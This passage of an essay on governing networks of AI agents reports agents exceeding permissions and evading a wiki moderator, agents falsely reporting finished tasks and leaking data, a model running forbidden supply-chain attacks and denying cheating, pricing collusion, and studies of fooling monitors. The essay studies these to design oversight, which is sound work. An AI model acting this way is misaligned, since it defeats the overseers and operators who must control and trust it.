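A separate group of agents spent May and June writing to a German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In early September, independent researchers published about 18,000 of the agents' posts, most of them from this wiki, on collusion.wiki. The researchers believe that the agents belonged to OpenAI but were not the group that attacked Hugging Face. Many of the agents used names like "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which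 OpenAI uses. Visits from OpenAI's offices began the day before the activity stopped.

These agents had to look up facts on the web rather than complete a hacking test. The questions usually came in a series of five. An agent might have 15 minutes for the first question and about a minute for each of the others, with a long break in between. It didn't know what would come next, but many agents received identical questions, so one that had finished could tell the others what to expect. The agents were allowed to read the web but not write to it. They found a way to write anyway, and began pooling answers in large numbers on 16 June. Over the next week they made around 13,000 edits.

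The wiki's moderator had noticed the agents on 2 June and was deleting their pages by hand. Business Today (2026) reports that this took at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks. On 19 June, an agent noticed that the pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, and made a backup whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer. The moderator had no way to switch off the agents. The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

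The researchers could see what the agents did but not their chains of thought, so they had to guess at much of the reasoning. They counted over 3,700 names, but this is not a reliable count of agents because the agents chose the names themselves. METR's searches turned up little reasoning about hiding from people, whereas Business Today reports that agents on the wiki discussed ways to conceal their behaviour.

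OpenAI did not disclose the episode at the time. After the researchers' report appeared, it acknowledged this and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. The moderator, who had to deal with the consequences, had no formal way to find out what was happening.

Volunteers have since looked for other cases and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes close to 30 agent edits on a chemistry teacher's wiki and over 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Most of these finds are small, and much of the activity has not been independently confirmed. The volunteers can usually read the posts but can't tell which company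 ran the agents. A network that keeps its messages public would therefore still need a reliable record of who operates each member.

### Millions of accounts and little organisation

Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, shows that agents do not always organise themselves when they can talk to one another. It works much like Reddit. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gained 2.6 million registered agents within weeks.

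Human communities depend on people answering one another. For comparison, *Form Without Function* (2026) cites figures from Reddit, where people who start a discussion take part in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their own threads, and between 30 and 60 per cent of interactions are mutual. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) looked for signs that agents on Moltbook answer one another, including repeated exchanges between the same agents and conversations that continue beyond a first reply. It found that engagement was "fast but shallow", with much duplicated or formulaic text.

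Attention and posting were also very uneven. *Form Without Function* measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same amount and close to 1 if one account has everything. For karma, the score that accounts earn from others' votes, it was 0.935, the same as if 6.5 per cent of accounts shared all the karma equally and the rest had none. For the number of posts it was 0.779, the same as if 22 per cent of accounts wrote all the posts in equal numbers.

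It is hard to tell how much of this behaviour came from the agents. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also finds little mutual exchange, but it treats Moltbook as a mixture of humans and AI because people wrote the agents' prompts and set their goals. The site's ownership check links an account to a person but doesn't show whether that person or the model wrote a particular post.

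On OpenAI's board, by contrast, about a third of what the agents posted was addressed to a particular agent. The most likely explanation is that those agents needed something from each other. An agent stuck on an impossible task could benefit from any reply, whereas an agent on Moltbook loses little if nobody answers. Members of a trading network also depend on each other, so in this respect the food network would be more like OpenAI's board than Moltbook, even though it has only thirty agents.

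### Agents with different owners

OpenAI's agents all belonged to one company. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, describes a February 2026 study of six OpenClaw agents that had individual owners and also dealt with other people. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and full control of their own virtual computers, and they could rewrite their own instructions. They talked with people and with each other on two Discord chat servers. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail.

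In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret from its owner, and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it suggested resetting its whole email account. It asked the researcher twice to confirm, instead of asking its owner, although she had no authority over it. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail, but didn't properly check that the secret was gone.

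Other agents gave sensitive information to people who were not their owners or accepted false identities. Some reported that they had finished a task when they had not. Agents also passed unsafe practices and defamatory claims to each other. In the food network, a false claim about a haulier could spread in the same way from one operator's agents to the next and end up in the reputation record, with each agent treating the previous one as its source.

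The study shows that these failures can happen, but it does not measure how often they do. The researchers were trying to cause them, and they ignored OpenClaw's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. But a voluntary network cannot fully follow that advice, because its members have to accept messages from agents whose operators they do not control.

These agents were far less persistent than the agents at OpenAI. They could schedule their own work but rarely did, and they usually asked people for detailed instructions. Humans started most of their actions. A group of such agents would be unlikely to organise an attack on its own, but an outsider could easily misuse one of its members.

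### Would better rules have made a difference?

The OpenAI incident is a poor guide to how often a voluntary network would go wrong. Many of the tasks were impossible, the agents had a reason to cheat, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the agents could do. In later tests, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they used the instructions and software that customers get. The agents probably also found it easier to work together because they were almost identical. They often understood cryptic messages at once, which METR thinks may be because they ran on the same or similar models. Agents from different developers might find it harder to work together, though Sol agents had no trouble joining a board dominated by another model.

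Nobody had designed any rules or oversight for the group, yet the agents waited when others asked them to, followed precedent, and gave up the email after a single veto. Supporters of voluntary networks can find this encouraging, because agents that did this much without a constitution might do better with a good one. A common minimum could require members to report break-ins to a named person, who would have the power to call a HOLD.

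The agents did have rules. Their instructions told them to use only the intended flaw, and they discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. OpenAI had also cut them off from each other and from the internet, which should have made its intentions clear. Once the agents had formed a group, they gave more weight to each other's requests than to the limits people had set. One researcher told METR that the agents' training in teamwork might explain why they treated such requests as instructions. If so, a voluntary network could have the same problem, because operators will want their agents to be good at teamwork.

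The sceptic has the stronger evidence. Most of the rules the agents respected helped the group reach its goal, and the agents broke the rules that stood in its way. The vetoed email is a partial exception, since it might have got them a dataset they wanted, but they had plenty of other ways to look for the same information. A reporting duty and a human HOLD would still be worth having, especially as some agents that thought of warning someone saw no way to do it. But if the food network's agents always stopped when a person asked them to delay a routine order, that would be weak evidence that they would also stop when stopping meant losing the whole contract.

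## What changes as the members grow more capable?

The abilities of the food network's agents affect how much they could gain by ignoring a request to stop and whether anyone would notice. These abilities can grow in three ways.

One member can become more capable than the rest. For example, a wholesaler might move its three agents to a new model while the other nine organisations keep the old one. The others would then find it harder to follow what the wholesaler's agents are doing.

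The members can also all become too capable for the people who oversee them. If all ten organisations buy the same upgrade, their agents can check each other as well as before, but the staff who approve orders and read logs have not improved. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may overload human oversight by acting faster than people can intervene, and that their messages to each other may drift into a form people cannot read.

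Finally, the network can gain abilities through better organisation, such as dividing up work or sharing discoveries, without any change in the agents themselves.

### When does breaking a rule pay?

The wholesaler that was tempted to steal a customer list had to weigh the gain against the risk of expulsion. In general, a member that cares only about its own payoff will obey a rule as long as

p × V ≥ g

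where p is the chance that the others catch and expel it, V is the value of what it would then lose, and g is what it gains from the breach.

A haulier's membership might be worth 100,000 euros over the time it expects to stay. It could sell a stolen customer list for 20,000 euros, but the other members have an 80 per cent chance of catching it. Its expected loss is 80,000 euros, so it does not sell the list. Then it upgrades its agents. The new agents are better at hiding what they do, which halves the chance of detection to 40 per cent, and they can reach more data, which triples the gain to 60,000 euros. The expected loss is now 40,000 euros, so the theft is profitable.

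Neither change alone would have made breaking the rules worthwhile. With only the lower chance of detection, the haulier would risk 40,000 euros to gain 20,000. With only the larger gain, it would risk 80,000 to gain 60,000. A network that examined the two changes separately could wrongly conclude that its rules still worked.

| What the network could change | Value after the upgrade | Value that restores obedience |
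|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection, through better monitors | 40% | At least 60% |
| Value of membership | 100,000 euros | At least 150,000 euros |
| Gain from a breach | 60,000 euros | At most 40,000 euros |

Smaller changes can also work together. A 50 per cent chance of detection and a membership worth 120,000 euros would just be enough.

Not every agent weighs up breaches like this. Developers train models to respect limits even when breaking them would be profitable. If this reluctance deters a breach as much as a guaranteed loss of c euros would, the condition becomes p × V + c ≥ g. A reluctance equivalent to 20,000 euros would stop the upgraded haulier from committing the breach.

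### How far apart could the members be?

METR measures a model's ability by how long a person would need to do the tasks it can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated these measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from another news outlet, so they are only a rough guide.

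Some members will run open-weight models, which anyone can download. In April, the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, that lag means the leading models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 3.2 times as long. When the best agent in the network can handle tasks that take a person 40 hours, an agent on the open model would handle tasks of about 13 to 22 hours. However, DeepSeek was judging its own model, and operators who are slow to upgrade could be much further behind.

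Such a difference can decide whether a model succeeds at a particular task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberate weakness, and tested whether models could take control of the company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The typical cost of a successful attack fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A single upgrade to a haulier's agents could therefore leave a grower defenceless against them, even if it had been safe a month earlier.

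AISI's test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But a small haulier may also have nobody watching its systems at night.

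The gap could be widest if one member were an AI developer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company has not released its most capable models, so an agent running on one of them could have abilities that the other members had no chance to test.

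Benchmarks may exaggerate what agents can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents there can handle only much shorter tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest, and that this gap is growing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's own update also found weaknesses. When models tried to design new tests of AI ability, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

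One explanation is that developers can most easily train models on tasks whose results a computer can check. A computer can easily check whether a stolen password works, but it is hard to check whether a haulier's explanation for a late delivery is honest. Agents may therefore get better at some kinds of breach before they get better at judging one another, which could be bad for the network. But capturing the network over many months would also take judgement, so agents may take longer to become capable of the most ambitious breaches.

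### Can weaker overseers catch stronger agents?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of detection depends on a capability gap. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They gave each model separate ratings as an evader and as an overseer, using the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

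p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_evader − E_overseer)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 36 per cent of the time if it is 100 points behind, and 9 per cent if it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ability scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

The last column of the table gives their estimates of successful oversight when the evader is 400 points ahead in general ability.

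| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find a secret killer among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right, without seeing the source text | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Evader | 10.0% |
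| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In all four games, success generally falls as the gap widens.

These estimates assume the best available use of intermediate overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next, until the chain reaches the strongest agent. For example, an agent might be 600 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, in a game where evaders are 300 points worse than overseers of equal ability. If skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, the agent is 300 points ahead in the game, and a direct check succeeds 15 per cent of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each check succeeds half the time, but both must succeed, which happens 25 per cent of the time.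 Three checks raise the figure to 26 per cent, and a fourth lowers it to 24. If evading were as easy as overseeing, adding intermediate models would only lower the chance of success.

With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the haulier's membership, worth 100,000 euros, could deter only breaches worth up to 10,000 euros. But the figures from the games shouldn't be applied directly. Engels and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier and told them to play the deceiver, and many of the hidden functions would have been obvious to a human programmer. All the overseers were also AIs, so the experiment doesn't measure how well human overseers would do.

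Backdoor Code is the game most like checking a new program for the tool store. Its results are less worrying than the table suggests. Even the strongest evaders won only about half their games against the weakest auditors. More capable models won more often because more of their hidden functions worked, not because they hid them better.

Overseers also have to succeed again with each new generation of agents. If each generation had a 10 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control would drop below half after seven generations. With a new generation every six months, that would take about three and a half years. If the chance were 1 per cent, it would take about 35 years. This calculation applies only to breaches the network could not undo, such as a capture of the tool store that locked everyone else out, and not to those it could recover from,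 such as the theft of one customer list.

In November 2026, AISI warned that the choice of attacks in a test can make a monitor look more reliable than it is. For instance, the members might test their monitor against crude thefts, while a capable agent would look for a kind of theft they had not thought of. Agents' plans may also be getting harder to read. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than Sol's. That would weaken monitors like OpenAI's, which depend on agents writing their plans down openly.

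### Do more capable agents break more rules?

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a comparison of three OpenAI models that AISI published in September 2026. AISI gave the models a simulated security test that allowed them to attack only certain targets. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and no real systems were involved.

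A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install, like the altered freight-price program. Astra completed one outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. In the food network, an agent could use fake accounts to fill the reputation record with praise for a harmful tool and drown out the member that had found the problem.

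Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer. However, Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation, and AISI concludes only that similar behaviour is possible outside one.

An agent completes an attack only if it is both willing to attack and able to succeed. Astra's higher rate of completed attacks therefore doesn't prove that it was nearly five times as willing to attack as Sol, since some of Sol's attempts may have failed.

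In July, by contrast, AISI found no clear link between greater ability and more frequent cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It counted as cheating any forbidden or out-of-scope action that a model took to reach its goal. The Decoder gives rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for Sol, 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI thinks that a model's training has a substantial influence. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the models often failed to admit cheating when AISI asked them about it, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

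OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents Astra as better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many serious warnings for Astra as for Sol. On another test, which recreated the conditions behind the Hugging Face attack, Astra never cheated. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated that attack, did not find it encouraging that specific kinds of misbehaviour had dropped from a high rate to about zero. One reason for doubt is that training can remove known failures and leave others in place. OpenAI also notes in the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

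AISI and OpenAI could both be right, because Astra may keep to its limits more often in ordinary work and still break them more often in the situation AISI created. A more capable model can also do more damage with fewer attempted breaches if more of them succeed. For example, a weaker agent that attempts 100 breaches and succeeds in 10 per cent of them completes 10, while a stronger one that attempts 50 and succeeds in half of them completes 25.

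Greater ability does not by itself make an agent more willing to break rules, but the network can't count on it to make the agent less willing. Each operator chooses its own model, and the other members can't see how the developer trained it.

### Better organisation with the same models

Agents can also become more dangerous without an upgrade. If each of the thirty agents has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw in the tool store on a given day, one agent working alone will probably need weeks to find it. If all thirty search independently and share what they find, there is a 79 per cent chance they will all know about the flaw by the end of the first day. OpenAI's agents gained abilities this way through their message board in July.

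*Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) predicts that much of AI's future growth will take the form of a society of many systems closely involved with people. It argues that intelligence depends on relationships and is not a single quantity, and it rejects the idea of a single AI that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone else. It compares the development of this society to major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single cells to many-celled animals.

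If Evans and colleagues are right, testing each new model on its own will miss some of the abilities a network gains. The Cooperative AI Foundation is seeking research on groups of agents that have goals or abilities nobody could predict from the members alone. Nobody yet knows how common such groups will be. Evans and colleagues' comparison with evolution is suggestive, but it doesn't show which abilities a network will gain or when.

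Sharing information helps honest members too. If one agent breaks a rule and each of the other 29 has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one will is 77 per cent. If 20 agents break it together, only 10 are left to notice, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. This is almost the same drop as after the haulier's upgrade, although nobody has changed a model. Even if the 10 did notice, they could hardly expel the other 20.

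### Capable members as guardians

The most hopeful view is that more capable agents will make the network safer. They can work out in advance that breaking the network's rules will not benefit them, and they can watch one another more closely than people could.

Foresight prevents some breaches. Suppose an agent is considering stealing the customer list and wrongly believes that it has only a 10 per cent chance of being caught. It expects to lose 10,000 euros and gain 20,000, so it steals the list. A more capable agent would realise that the chance is 80 per cent and leave the list alone. But it would also recognise when a breach would benefit it, as the larger GPT-6 model apparently did in the group-leadership game.

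The evidence for using capable agents as monitors is better. In three of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied, overseers gained more from general ability than evaders did. If an evenly matched overseer and evader both improved by 200 points in general ability, the overseer might gain 200 points of skill in the game and the evader 100. The overseer would then win 64 per cent of the time instead of half. In the fourth game, Backdoor Code, evaders gained more. If the two gains in the example were swapped, the overseer would win only 36 per cent of the time.

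Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight in which overseers start with an advantage and benefit more from getting smarter than the agents they oversee. The food network could try a debate before it accepts a new tool, with one agent defending the tool, another looking for faults, and a third judging. This would work only if the two debaters really were opponents, since capable agents might cooperate to deceive the judge.

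Capable monitors would help most if all the members improved together, although people would then have to trust reports they could not check themselves. Monitors would help less if only the wholesaler had upgraded, because only its own agents could follow what it was doing, and it could not credibly inspect itself.

Astra's behaviour in the AISI test suggests a simpler safeguard. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. A network could send such requests to a person and block the action unless that person explicitly approved it. This would build on a habit that some capable agents already have, but it would not stop an agent that never asked.

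Making membership more valuable deters ordinary theft but does little to deter capture. Suppose membership is worth 100,000 euros to each of ten organisations. One that took a tenth of the other nine's benefits would gain 90,000 euros, so to deter it, the others would need a 90 per cent chance of catching it in time to expel it. If the value of membership doubled, both its potential gain and its potential loss would double, so the others would still need a 90 per cent chance.

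Reducing the possible gain is more dependable, because overseers don't have to keep up with the agents they watch. If each agent could read only its own operator's customer data, the upgraded haulier might be able to steal only data worth 20,000 euros. A 20 per cent chance of detection would then be enough. As with other bounded agents, the members would still have to watch for combined permissions.

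Detection cannot deter a member once a breach is worth more than the member would lose by expulsion. If the haulier's possible gain tripled again, to 180,000 euros, it would profit from the theft even if the others were certain to catch it, because they could take away only the 100,000 euros that membership is worth. The network would need a heavier penalty than expulsion, which a purely voluntary network does not have.

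## Who could enforce a rule on every member?

To impose a heavier penalty than expulsion, someone needs the power to take a member's money or to stop an agent when its operator won't. The members could set up a body to do this, or rely on outsiders such as courts, model developers and the companies that rent out servers.

### Agents write the rules, people pay the penalties

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a detailed plan for enforcement from inside the network. Ruan and Zhang worry that when agents with different owners work together, no person can see which rules the agents actually follow. In AgentCity, the agents write the working rules, ordinary software carries them out, and people judge disputes and impose penalties.

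The rules are smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, a public record that no single party can alter. Anyone can read these programs, whereas a language model's reasoning is opaque. People write the foundational contracts, which set the network's purpose and hard limits, and the agents cannot change them. People also write the procedures for voting and judging.

Suppose the food network's agents wanted a new way to share out winter deliveries. At least five agents would have to sponsor the proposal. After a straw poll and up to three rounds of discussion, each agent would rank all the options, and the vote would count if at least 18 of the thirty agents (60 per cent) took part. Software would then check the winning option against the limits people had set.

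Every agent, and every tool or agent it creates, has a human owner on record. Owners pay a deposit when they register an agent. If the agent cheats, a panel of at least five people can freeze it and take the deposit, so the penalty falls on someone with legal standing and something to lose.

A deposit increases what a member loses if expelled. With a deposit of 125,000 euros on top of a membership worth 100,000, the upgraded haulier would stand to lose 225,000, and an 80 per cent chance of detection would be just enough to deter a theft worth 180,000. But a small grower might be unable to lock up that much money.

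The judges pay deposits too, which they lose if they turn out to be corrupt. With the deposits that Ruan and Zhang recommend, bribing four members of a five-person panel would cost 80 per cent of the value at stake. They call such bribery economically irrational, but that is true only if the briber can extract less than that. A thief who could take 90,000 euros from a project worth 100,000 would make a profit after paying 80,000 in bribes.

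### Does aligning each agent align the group?

Ruan and Zhang claim that if each agent answers to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the agents will collectively do what people want. This is most plausible when an owner is harmed. If an agent steals a wholesaler's customer list, the wholesaler will demand a penalty, which gives the agent's owner a reason to correct it.

The hauliers' freight rates are a counterexample, because no owner in the network has a strong reason to object to them. The software check might not block them either. It covers budgets, whether agents have the necessary abilities, the division of powers and whether tasks fit together, and a minimum freight rate could pass all four tests. The human panel could step in, but only if its members looked after shoppers' interests as well as the network's.

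Almost none of this has had a real test. The April 2026 version reports only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts, which showed that the simulation works and that different rules produce measurably different results. Ruan and Zhang call all their claims hypotheses and, to their credit, published in advance what would count against them. For example, they predict that agents will complete more than 80% of their projects under the full system and fewer than 40% without any governance.

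The main experiment will run 200 agents, 15 per cent of them hostile, for 200 rounds. Halfway through, another fifteen hostile agents will join, including five that vote as a bloc. But these five will submit identical rankings, which is the easiest kind of coordination to detect, and a fixed program will stand in for the human panel. Even a good result would therefore not show whether real judges would be as consistent, or whether real owners would correct their agents when penalised.

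Independent tests would be especially valuable because both researchers work for the NetX Foundation. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) builds the same division of powers into a larger system that uses the NETX token.

### A written ban compared with a fine

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler institution, using pairs of agents that run competing firms in a simulated market. Both firms can make the same two products, and each round they decide how much of each to produce. The more they produce in total, the lower the price. Economists call this Cournot competition.

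The experiment builds on a market that Lin and colleagues used in 2024. In their version, the price of a product was 100 minus half the total quantity. One firm could make the first product for 40 and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. If both firms compete in both products, the price settles at about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only the product it can make more cheaply, it can charge 70 and earn 1,800. Lin and colleagues found that agents often divided the market this way, although they were not told to collude and could not message each other.

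Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts prohibited collusion. In the third, a program monitored the public production figures and could issue a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a temporary ban from the market. Firms that changed their behaviour could return to good standing.

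The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each condition had 90 runs. The collusion score ranges from 0 to 4 and is based on how much more the firms specialise and how much more one firm dominates each product than under normal competition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
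| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall. Pairs running on Grok-4 Fast colluded less with it, but pairs running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more, and their collusion score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties lowered the score for all six pairs. The program issued penalties in all but 9 of the 90 runs, for a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 temporary bans.

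The fines work by making collusion unprofitable. In the example above, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 a round. A fine of 35 per cent of the higher profit is 630, so it deters a firm that expects a fine in more than 56 per cent of rounds. If the fine takes the whole profit, a 20 per cent chance of being fined is enough.

These results probably overstate the benefit, because the score measures specialisation and dominance, the same two things the program looked for. Firms could also raise prices by both producing less of everything, and the score would not reflect that. The program had other signals that might catch firms moving in step. Profits fell, but the drop includes the fines, so it does not show how much prices fell. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds. They also chose the penalties after trying several versions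 in the same kind of market, so they might work less well in other kinds of market.

The main difficulty in applying this to a voluntary network is that these firms could not leave. The program deducted fines directly from their profits, and a banned firm had nowhere else to sell. A haulier in the food network could withdraw its agents instead of paying. Penalties seem to restrain agents better than instructions do, but whoever imposes them must control the members' money or their access to the market.

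### Would the enforcer become a ruler?

Giving someone that kind of power raises an old problem in political philosophy. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) imagines people without a state who pay private agencies to protect them. Eventually, two agencies will disagree about which of their clients is right, and may fight. If one keeps winning, the other's clients will switch to it. If each is stronger in its own area, people will join whichever agency is stronger where they live. If the two are evenly matched, they will tire of fighting and agree on a common court with authority over both.

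In each case, one system comes to dominate each area without anyone planning it. The same could happen in the food network. If the buying and transport groups had separate judges who disagreed about whether a haulier had cheated a grower, the groups would soon need a common judge. Agents may also reach this point faster than people, because they can change protectors within minutes and there are no separate territories online where several agencies could each stay dominant.

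The economist Tyler Cowen's *Law as a Public Good* (1992) considers agencies that keep the peace by joining an arbitration network. The network must be able to punish an agency that ignores a ruling, for instance by getting all the others to stop dealing with it. But it can use the same power to punish an agency that charges less than the others, or to keep out new competitors. A network strong enough to keep the peace is therefore strong enough to become a cartel, and perhaps eventually a government. In the food network, a majority that can expel a wholesaler for skipping tool inspections can also expel a haulier for cutting its rates.

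David Friedman replied in *Law as a Private Good* (1994) that agencies don't need a common network. Each pair can choose its own arbitrator, so there is no network from which the others could expel a price-cutter. An agency that refused to deal with a newcomer would also suffer from their unsettled disputes. Ten organisations would need 45 arbitration agreements, and a thousand would need 499,500. Negotiating that many might be impractical for human lawyers, but AI agents could do it cheaply, so Friedman's reply is stronger for agents than for people.

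However, whoever controls the food network's tool store and reputation record can cut a member off from all nine others at once, whatever their separate agreements say. An agreement between two members also protects only those two. A grower and a haulier could settle every dispute fairly and still pass an altered program to the other members.

In *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003), Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham reply differently, by distinguishing agreements that members want to keep from agreements that each member would like to break. Once all the other agents use one message format, an agent only hurts itself by using another. In a price cartel, however, each member gains by undercutting the rest. A network may therefore be able to maintain common standards without being strong enough to fix prices. They cite the record of business networks before competition law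 as support.

This works well for message formats and contact files, but most safety rules are more like a cartel agreement, which members can gain by breaking. The upgraded haulier gains by stealing the customer list, and a careless member saves money by skipping inspections. Enforcing such rules takes the kind of power that worries Cowen. Cartels may be more stable among agents than among people. The agents in the Cournot experiment divided the market without an enforcer, and an agent that can match a price cut within seconds leaves its competitors little to gain from cutting prices.

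Cowen's objection is therefore more serious for AI agents than for the agencies he had in mind. The members could limit the danger by giving their enforcement body a short list of safety breaches to punish and no say over prices. But somebody would have to keep the body within those limits, and a majority of members might prefer that it exceed them. A competition authority could do this, but the network would then no longer govern itself entirely.

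### Conditions of entry

An outside authority could also decide which agents may take part. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would let agents trade only in markets with strict entry conditions. Each agent would have an unforgeable identifier linking it, and any agents it helps create, to a legal owner whose identity the market has verified. It would also need a certificate showing that it resists manipulation, and would run in its own closed environment. Before a high-stakes task, it might have to deposit a bond, which could go to the victim if it acted maliciously or negligently.

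Authorised overseers would have to be able to stop every agent and any work it had delegated. Tomašev and colleagues want the market to track delegated work so that overseers can stop the whole chain. They also ask for a safe way to restart it. Without one, people may hesitate to stop an agent if a false alarm would ruin a day's deliveries.

Gates would separate the market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and a person would approve consequential actions before they took effect outside the market. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a market is valuable only if it can affect the outside world, and that every gate could let something harmful through. Agents might also send more requests than people can check. A network might have no gates at all. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that agent economies can emerge with open boundaries and without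 anyone designing them, and suggests that only higher-risk sectors may require testing in a sealed environment first.

Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the exact triggers for intervention secret and change them regularly, because capable agents that knew the triggers would stay just below them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, by contrast, publish every rule and penalty. Members can hardly consent to rules they can't read, but they could agree to surprise inspections, as taxpayers do. The food network could publish its ban on copying customer data without announcing whose logs it will read next.

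All this needs some central infrastructure, which powerful people or the agents themselves might take control of. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger but don't explain how to prevent it. Many of their other measures are still only proposals.

### Who could stop an agent?

An identity record is useful only if somebody can act on it. Suppose a haulier's agent starts sending false invoices on a Saturday night and the haulier doesn't answer the phone. Several other parties might be able to intervene.

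| Who | What they could do | What might get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Switch off the agent | It may be unavailable or unwilling |
| The model's developer | Block the account through which the agent uses the model | The agent may run on a downloaded model |
| The computing provider | Suspend the agent's server | The agent may have a copy elsewhere |
| The payment provider | Freeze the agent's account | The agent can still do anything that costs nothing |
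| Whoever runs the tool store or registry | Block access or remove the agent's entry | The agent can still deal with outsiders |

A computing provider is unlikely to shut down a paying customer's server because a grower it has never heard of complains. The members could have each operator authorise its provider in advance to suspend an agent whenever two named people ask. Requiring two people, and reviewing each suspension quickly, would make it harder for a member to shut down a competitor with a false complaint.

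Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose an agent that stops by default unless people renew its permission. In each period, people whom the agent affects can pay to support its continued operation or to have it halted. For each side, the mechanism adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

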